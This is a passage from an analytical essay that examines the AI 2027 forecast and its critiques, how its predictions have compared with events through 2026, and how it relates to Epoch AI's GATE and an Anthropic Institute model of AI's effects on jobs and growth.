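On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add 36 doublings but delay Jurkovic's date by only 15 months. When someone tried this in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

The critic also found that the written explanation didn't always match the code. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans in 2026. Instead of this curve, the simulation used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The explanation lists those ranges, but a reader could easily think the result came from the data. A graph that members of the team shared online, which showed the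 time horizon rising steeply, didn't come from the model.

A more basic problem is that METR had only eleven data points, too few to show which curve is right. The critic fitted two faster-than-exponential formulas to them, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave one of a few months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of the corrections and paid the critic $500. They defended the use of judgement, since there wasn't enough data to measure every factor that mattered. They also defended the curve, arguing that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably easier than going from one day to ten. Even without the curve, Lifland said, the rest of the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. By then he had revised the model and moved its median to 2029 or 2030.

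The critic was right that the model looked more like a measurement than it was, but it still had some use. Kokotajlo had moved his own median back to 2028 partly because of the model, so it didn't just illustrate what he already believed.

Lifland and Jurkovic later found another error themselves. They had meant the research multiplier to rise gradually as AI approached a superhuman coder. If it started at 1.1 and ended at 8.5, it should have been 1.87 halfway there, but a bug made it 3.06. Correcting this alone delayed the model's median forecast by about nine months.

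In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced all of this with a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts when companies will reach the Automated Coder, which is when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. It then covers the automation of research taste, which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and finally how fast AI improves once it does all the research. Like GATE, the model tracks effective compute. GATE uses the human brain and evolution to estimate how much is needed for full automation, while the new model extrapolates METR's time horizon.

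The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had. Most of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding, and less of it came from new evidence about AI. A forecast that moves by years when its equations are improved should have wide error bars, and Lifland's does. His median for the arrival of an Automated Coder was 2032, with a 10% chance that it comes by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2085.

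The required time horizon is also still a matter of judgement. In 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years to one after a new Claude model impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project.

### AI as a normal technology

Even a correct forecast of coding ability might be of little use for predicting AI's effect on the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

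Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products, and from the even slower adaptation of organisations and laws. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals bought. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on real patients. An experience like that gives hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to consist of directing and checking AI.

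Their argument about slow diffusion is a weak objection to the events of early 2027, because OpenBrain builds and uses its coding AI in the same offices and doesn't have to persuade a customer or wait for a regulator. It is a much stronger objection to the robot factories of 2028, which need land, power, suppliers and permission. AI 2027 gets past these obstacles by assuming that AI is clever enough to manage the construction and win over governments. It does leave one institution fairly slow, the American drug regulator, which still processes new medicines at a pace AI would consider excruciating.

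In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do roughly everything people can, and that AI this capable would not be normal at all if it arrived soon. They also agreed that it may not arrive this decade, and that governments should watch for any company trying to set off an intelligence explosion in secret. They still disagree, mainly about how soon such AI will come and how much the world would slow it down. Acemoglu and Erdil disagree about timing in much the same way.

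### What a detailed story can and can't show

Every detail added to a story makes the whole less likely. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. The events in AI 2027 aren't independent, since AI that automates coding on schedule makes automated research soon afterwards more likely. The chance of the full story is still small, and AI 2027 presents it as one of many possible futures.

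Readers tend to make the opposite mistake. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people thought a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake made the flood easier to imagine. A vivid account of AI transforming the economy could also make that outcome seem more likely than it is, especially if a professional writer helped to write it.

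On the other hand, AI 2027's details make it possible to check. Its statement that "the stock market has gone up 30% in 2026" can be compared with the actual figure, whereas almost any set of statistics would be consistent with a claim like "AI will transform the economy." But AI 2027 doesn't give a range for each figure, so if the market rose 20%, a reader couldn't tell whether to count the forecast as a success or a failure. *Timelines Forecast* gives ranges, but only for AI's abilities.

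Some details of the scenario also matter much more than others. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Without that theft, the politics would change but the economic argument would hardly be affected. However, if coding isn't automated until 2032, almost every economic event after March 2027 would have to happen later too. That delay would show that AI 2027 was wrong about timing, but not whether automated research would lead to the growth it describes.

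AI 2027 invites critics to write their own branches from wherever they think the story first goes wrong. A useful branch for examining its economic claims would start in late 2027, keep the same superhuman AI, assume ordinary delays in building factories, and give a GDP figure for each year.

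## How AI 2027 has compared with events since 2025

In the twenty months since AI 2027 came out, its own team has twice compared the scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, while the stock market has risen much less than it does there.

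### The pace multiplier

The team's method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are broadly following it. If they are, the team estimates how fast they are moving relative to the schedule and adjusts its forecasts to match. The pace multiplier expresses that speed:

pace multiplier = months to reach a point in the scenario ÷ months it really took

A multiplier of 1x means events are on schedule. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, a little under three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication. That gives a multiplier of just under 0.5x, or 0.44x by the team's more exact figure.

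The same sum, turned round, gives new dates for events that haven't happened yet. Agent-2, the AI that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research, appears in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 0.75x it would arrive after

21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months

which is August 2027. Later events slip further. The superhuman AI of December 2027 would be almost eleven months late.

This assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario, which is doubtful because AI 2027 doesn't move at a steady speed. At a constant 65%, the period between automated coding and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

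### The February and August grades

The table shows the main results from February.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion at end of 2025 | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44x |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | well behind |
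| METR's 80% time horizon | two versions | – | 1.04x or 0.66x |
| AI's uplift to AI research | – | estimated, not observed | 0.17x |
| Computing power | – | growing roughly as predicted | mostly on pace |

The best SWE-bench score when the scenario began was 72%, so by mid-2025 it had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, expecting a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual best was 81%. The largest training run may also have been smaller than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies rarely publish these figures.

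Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and both happened. But it overestimated the leading company's advantage. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top companies at two months or less.

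In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August and settled on a central figure of about 75%. They thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made computing power a national priority, as it does in that chapter. Nardo found that Kokotajlo had also got the politics wrong in his earlier scenario.

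### How much the score depends on the graders' choices

The team grades its own work, and as a publisher of AI forecasts it has an interest in a verdict of "roughly on track, a bit slow." But some of its choices lowered the score, most clearly the uplift grade of 0.17x. The team can't observe uplift directly, and after publishing AI 2027 it lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025.

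As a hypothetical example, suppose the scenario has uplift rising steadily from 1.2x to 1.4x over ten months, and the forecasters later decide that it really rose from 1.1x to 1.24x. The gain was 0.14 instead of 0.2, or 70% of what they predicted. But the scenario reaches 1.24x after only two months, so the pace multiplier is 0.2x. Most of that shortfall comes from the lower starting point. The shortfall is real, since less help from AI means slower research, but it doesn't mean that uplift is growing at a fifth of the predicted rate.

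The result also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, as a footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains. They reasonably preferred the first method, because they are much less certain about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much there will be. An event 21 months into the scenario would happen in April 2028 at 58% of the scenario's pace, and in May 2027 at 84%.

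The time horizon has two grades, one for each prediction the team had published. AI was slightly ahead of a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which coding is automated in March 2027, but well behind the curve on the erroneous graph that team members had shared online.

By August the team had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from its grading, and had split uplift into two measures, one for publicly available AI and one for AI that companies use internally. Dropping a target once its date has passed is defensible, because a missed score from a year ago is weak evidence of the current pace. But removing the mid-2025 SWE-bench prediction, one of the worst misses, would have raised the overall score, while removing the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, would have lowered it. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore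 may not be due only to AI catching up with the scenario.

The largest miss in August was a survey measure of how prominent AI is to the public. The team wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to its members than a year earlier. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that forecasters who spend their days among people interested in AI are poor judges of its prominence to the public. A team member accepted that outsiders should trust the survey over the team's impressions, but noted that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving the survey measure out would have raised the measured pace.

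An outsider with no connection to the team has also been tracking 53 of the scenario's predictions. As of April 2026, the tracker's verdicts were:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Without the predictions that are still emerging or can't yet be tested, the share is 27 of 31, or 87%. The tracker's maintainer says most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, while several about security came true early. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, an ability AI 2027 gives to Agent-2 about a year later. But the tracker marks only four predictions as behind, which is hard to reconcile with "most" unless many of the late ones count as emerging. The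 tracker is also less independent than it looks, because it uses the AI Futures Project's grades as one of its reference points.

### Revenue, valuation and the stock market

Checking the economic claims takes less judgement, because companies and stock exchanges publish the figures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo named two of these claims to watch. AI 2027 has the leading AI company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026.

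| Measure | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic, 31 October) |
| Value of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | $1.6–2.2 trillion (Anthropic, 3 December) |
| Stock market's rise during 2026 | 30% | about 11% (S&P 500, November) |

The revenue figure comes from a company filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Annualised revenue, or run rate, scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, so one exceptional month can inflate it. Anthropic's actual revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). That is equivalent to $67 billion a year, still well above the prediction. Todd compares the figures for September 2026, when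 the scenario's leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion and Anthropic had around $65 billion.

In the scenario, revenue grows from $38 billion to $55 billion in the last three months of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $81 billion around the end of March 2027, 24 months after publication. Anthropic reached that level after 19 months, which gives a pace multiplier of roughly 1.25x.

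This is the scenario's best economic result, and it matters because customers pay for the work AI does for them, regardless of its test scores. Coding agents brought in a growing share of the revenue. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by February 2026, nine months after its release. But $81 billion is only about 0.25% of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. It could grow severalfold without making much difference to national output. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the same filing includes a warning of slower growth ahead.

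Valuation is harder to grade, even though Anthropic went public in November, the first major AI company to do so according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On 3 December, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put its value at nearly $2.2 trillion, at $122.14 a share. The same day, the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 gave $1.57 trillion, at $118.86 a share, in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). The two share prices differ by less than 3%, so the publications must be counting different numbers of shares, roughly 18 billion and 13 billion. With a few weeks to go, Anthropic is 12% short of the prediction on the higher count and 37% short on the lower. One member of the AI 2027 team has since read the scenario as implying $3 trillion by December, which would widen the gap.

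The stock market prediction has done worst. AI 2027 doesn't name an index, but the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies, is the usual choice. It ended 2025 at about 6,846, so the predicted 30% rise would take it to about 8,900. In November 2026 it stood at about 7,632, up a little over 11%, and it would have to gain another 17% by the end of December to reach that level. The leading AI company has earned more than the scenario predicted, but the stock market has risen much less than predicted.

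### Why the forecasts moved in 2026

The team also changed its AI forecasts three times during the year. The table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead first published a forecast with the team in August.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

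The main evidence in April was METR's time horizon. METR's revised test showed a faster trend, which new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, based on one person's impression of one model. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new rate, which is roughly a third of his eighteen-month shift.

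The August forecast relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to replacing a company's programmers. The team's preferred method was now to extrapolate coding uplift at AI companies. It assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, the uplift needed at 20x and the doubling time at 5 months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.2x, the top of the range METR had measured in a recent study, the same calculation would give May 2029. METR thought its result was too low, partly because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

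The team's full model also counts AI's help with research, which brings the date forward. It can use uplift, company revenue or time horizons to set the level of AI needed, and for Kokotajlo all three gave similar dates. He took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, but it isn't a strong reason, because the same person chose the inputs to all three and each feeds the same model. Lifland and colleagues concede that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simpler uplift calculation before choosing his own inputs. Lifland's range remained very wide, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder comes after October 2070.

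The AI 2027 forecasters also clarified that their dates now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. This makes the forecast clearer but harder to score, because if companies do slow down and the date passes, nobody will know whether the forecast was right.

The largest change came less than three months later, on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

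The AI 2027 team's main evidence was a report by METR, whose researchers had examined Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the team calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. A result that unlikely is a good reason to doubt the model and some reason to doubt the estimate. The team mostly doubted the model. It kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, and in these the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But these simulations were a small and unusual group, in which AI typically had the research judgement of a median human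 researcher by September 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The team said it had published quickly because of the urgency and hadn't reached strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article but is more doubtful in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause of faster progress, but had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more experiments to run. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth of computing power for experiments would by itself speed up progress by 24%. Google DeepMind's recent return to the front rank also casts some doubt on the team's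 account, because a laboratory that had fallen behind should have struggled to catch up if progress now depended mainly on the quality of a company's internal AI.

METR's report covers only AI research, which is the most important objection for the economy. Tadepalli points out that many people with later forecasts already expected AI to become good at AI research. They doubt that it would then quickly learn work for which companies have little data and no clear test of success, much like the tasks that Acemoglu calls hard. The report has no evidence on whether it would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the team's revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

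### What early accuracy says about 2027

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario, and called the mid-2025 predictions the easiest to verify. A one-month delay on a four-month prediction means that events moved at 0.8 times the predicted pace. If that pace continued, Agent-2 would be five months late.

The early predictions were also easier because most of them extended existing trends. A good grade on them shows that those trends continued, which is evidence against the view that AI was about to stall. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because Narayanan and Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, could have expected most of the same results. Forecasters can agree about future test scores and still disagree completely about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters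 predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. People who expect human-level AI later may think that tests are a poor guide to it.

How much AI speeds up AI research is the early measure that matters most for 2027, because everything in the later part of the scenario depends on it. It is also the least settled. In February the team graded it at 0.17x, the lowest grade it gave, but in November the team put it five months ahead of schedule. AI's contribution may really have grown that quickly, but the February grade relied on the team's own estimate of uplift, while the November one relied on METR's guess about causes.

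None of the graded measures covers the step from superhuman research to rapid economic growth. In AI 2027, that step depends on how quickly people and machines can build robot factories, so the 0.75x pace of progress in software, revenue and computing power does not show when it would happen.

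## AI 2027 and Epoch AI's projections compared by what they imply for 2030

In both AI 2027 and GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, the economy is growing faster by 2030 than any large economy ever has. In AI 2027 the acceleration starts with automated research inside one company, while in GATE it comes from investment and automation across the economy.

GATE is also much harder to refute than AI 2027. Each of AI 2027's dated predictions can fail, but GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and a bad forecast for 2027 counts only against one set of values for them. Being able to change those values makes GATE better for finding out which assumptions matter.

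### Research first, or everything at once?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the view that an intelligence explosion will come first and an industrial explosion will follow. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this view the standard story. Erdil and Barnett start with the period from 1988 to 2022, when private research and development (R&D) added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity, and public R&D perhaps as much again. Labour productivity grew by 1.9% a year, so R&D explains only about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more capital. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so AI that could do both would earn far more from ordinary work.

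AI research might be an exception, because better AI can improve the next AI. Erdil and Barnett accept that if researchers' effort were all it took, a runaway improvement in software would be about as likely as not. But researchers also need chips to run experiments on. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is that elasticity and s is the chips' initial share of the research inputs, then even unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of chips can raise research output only by a factor of

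s^(−σ/(1−σ))

Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and s at one half, the speed-up is limited to about 5x. In AI 2027, algorithmic progress is 50 times faster than normal by September 2027. An elasticity of 0.85 would allow that, so a small change in the elasticity, which nobody has measured well, raises the limit about tenfold.

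Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, gives the team's general answer to such objections in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time needed to build a factory. The scenario mainly disputes the first kind. He argues that smarter researchers get more out of each chip, and that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. In the formula above, choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding chips, so it raises the limit.

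His reply is reasonable, but the history he cites can't show how fast algorithms would improve without new chips, because computing power for experiments was also growing three- to fourfold a year. AI 2027 itself reflects part of Epoch's point. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain uses 25% of its computing power for experiments and only 6% to run its 250,000 AI researchers, according to the AI Futures Project.

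Erdil and Barnett also think AI will take over ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do need nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and directing studies. AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so they expect several waves of highly visible job losses, in many industries, before growth becomes explosive.

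This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. AI 2027's scenario also requires AI to automate only AI research first. The evidence from 2026 favours that order of events so far. METR's researchers found AI speeding up research inside Anthropic while its effects on national employment remained small. But Erdil and Barnett's claim is about fully automating research, which goes far beyond speeding it up.

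AI 2027 and Epoch AI disagree less than they appear to about where AI's economic value will come from. Most of the growth in AI 2027 comes from robots building factories in 2028, which is broad automation. This is compatible with Epoch's headline claim, even though AI 2027 predicts that automated research will come first.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues offer a way to compare these forecasts on one scale. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published their paper in September 2026. In its task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. Five inputs describe AI in each scenario.

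| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Uplift when they do | 1.35x to 1.57x | 1.35x | 1.57x | 2.2x |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

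Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI does. It is 1.4% now, and by 2030 it reaches 4%, 12% or 30%. (In this paper "2030" means the start of that year.) The gain in TFP is then roughly

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × share affected × frequency of use × ln(uplift)

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the substantial scenario that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. This is Acemoglu's method with different labels, and the modest scenario nearly reproduces his sum: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 gives 0.72%, against his 0.66%.

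As in Acemoglu's estimate, extra investment makes GDP rise by more than TFP. The low elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5, holds GDP back. If AI makes contract reviews 10% cheaper relative to other work, firms order only about 5% more, so they spend less on contract reviews in total. Spending shifts to the tasks AI hasn't improved, and those limit output. GATE's default implies an elasticity of 0.61, so the two models make similar assumptions about bottlenecks.

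The last part of the model covers job search. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. As AI takes over some of their tasks, pay in these jobs has to fall relative to other pay, or employers lay people off. Pay adjusts slowly, closing about half the gap each year. Laid-off workers can look for jobs outside their own group, as when an accountant applies to be an electrician, but in normal times such a search is only 17% as effective as one inside it. The substantial scenario lowers this to 8% and the extreme one to 4%, partly because so many people would be searching at once. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations lose workers faster than other occupations hire them.

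| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
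| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital, while electricians and care workers gain about as much as office workers lose. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would require transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

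Some of these numbers are sensitive to assumptions. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ranges from 9% below the no-AI path to 30% above it, depending on how quickly the economy can add capital. The split between lower pay and higher unemployment depends on how fast pay adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, cognitive wages fall by 42% but cognitive unemployment is only 2.6%, lower than it is today. An extreme scenario could therefore arrive without any rise in unemployment, and a test based only on the unemployment rate would miss it.

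### Which forecast belongs to which scenario

Korinek and colleagues match the modest scenario to forecasts by Acemoglu and the OECD. They match the substantial scenario to forecasts from 2023 to 2025, including those by Goldman Sachs and by Aghion and Bunel. They match the extreme scenario to Korinek and Suh, GATE and AI 2027.

The scenarios match the forecasts only loosely. Acemoglu projects a GDP gain of about 1% over ten years, and the modest scenario passes that in roughly half the time. The extreme scenario is much milder than the forecasts it represents. GATE's default run has growth of 23% as early as 2027, and the robot economy in AI 2027 could triple in a year.

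GATE and the extreme scenario differ more on when AI will automate tasks than on how much growth that automation will produce. In GATE, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, which happens in 2027. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of tasks in 2030, and growth is 15%. GATE produces somewhat more growth from the same amount of automation, largely because it can put vast numbers of digital workers on each automated task, whereas the model behind the extreme scenario allows only a 2.2x uplift.

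AI 2027 fits the scale less well. The Anthropic Institute's model has no robots, so AI can never affect more than the 62% of work done in cognitive occupations. Its research feedback is also weak. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than without AI, because research funding grows only with GDP and new ideas get harder to find. The paper acknowledges that the model can't produce an explosion driven by research and that its innovation effects are probably too low. To represent rapid AI self-improvement, the user has to choose a larger uplift. The model can therefore be used to explore how the first stage of a scenario like AI 2027 might affect jobs and pay, but not to judge whether the events of AI 2027 are plausible.

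Anthropic published the paper and has a commercial interest in the result, as it did with its earlier productivity estimate. One of the paper's key inputs comes from records of how people use Claude, and the team used Claude to help write the paper. But Acemoglu, Cunningham and Moll all commented on a draft, and the modest scenario would do little to help Anthropic sell its products. The paper gives no probabilities, so it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. It shows what someone would have to believe about AI to expect each outcome.

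### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

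Of the respondents, 52% expect AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. For a Nobel-level discovery, 39% expect AI to make one by 2030, and 40% say it never will. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by then, people to use it for 40% of what it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job. When the researchers ran the model with each person's answers, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and growth of 5.3% a year.

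Nobody in the survey forecast that growth rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.5%. People may expect capable AI without working out its effect on GDP, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

The result also depends on how the question is worded. The median cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will handle 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When the same group was asked about their own jobs, the median answer was 27% of their hours. Using the 27% would put AI's reach at about 17% of the economy's tasks, below even the modest scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed to run the model. For inputs they hadn't asked about, the researchers used values from the substantial scenario, which probably pulled the results towards it.

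### Why the data can't yet choose between them

The paper's scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, which matters for testing any of these forecasts. They all start from the same readings in mid-2026, when AI did 1.4% of the work, and small differences in growth take time to add up. By the paper's equations, AI will have raised TFP by 0.4% at the end of 2027 in the modest scenario and by 2.4% in the extreme one, a gap about a sixth as large as the one in 2030.

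As of 2026, AI has had little visible effect on the labour market. Both the modest and the extreme scenarios predict as much at this point, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about 2030.

The scenarios should diverge in AI's share of work sooner than in GDP. At the end of 2027, when GDP would still be hard to interpret, AI does 2.2% of all work in the modest scenario and 7.5% in the extreme one. But the starting figure of 1.4% is partly a guess. Census surveys found 18% of American firms using AI in late 2025, and the researchers chose 10% for how often people use it on suitable tasks, because firms that have AI apply it to only some of their work. If a new survey next year found AI doing 3% of all work, the higher figure could reflect rapid growth or better measurement. Distinguishing the two would require repeating the same survey.

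### Three tests

In May 2026, AI Frontiers proposed three tests that use data American agencies largely collect already. It judged that the evidence then favoured the sceptics on all three.

The first indicator is wages by occupation. If copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up, AI Frontiers would conclude that Acemoglu is right that AI can do only easy tasks. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, it would conclude that AI is starting to do hard ones. In May, the gaps weren't shrinking.

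The trouble is that falling pay for copywriters and rising pay for electricians is also what the extreme scenario predicts, on a much larger scale. By 2030, cognitive pay falls relative to other pay by 0.7% in the modest scenario, 6% in the substantial one and 34% in the extreme one. Nurses and teachers would be more informative. They count as cognitive workers in the Anthropic Institute's model, so their pay should fall behind electricians' if AI is spreading to hard tasks, and shouldn't if Acemoglu is right. (The model exaggerates this by paying everyone in a group the same wage.)

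The second test is whether adoption spreads from technology and finance into heavily regulated sectors such as health care. In May, Census data put AI use below 10% in most sectors, but AI Frontiers argues that the trend matters more than the level. If adoption levelled off in hospitals, that would be evidence against the substantial and extreme scenarios, and against GATE, which does not model regulators. It would be little evidence either way about AI 2027, in which military procurement is still slowing AI down in late 2026 and the drug regulator is still slow in 2028.

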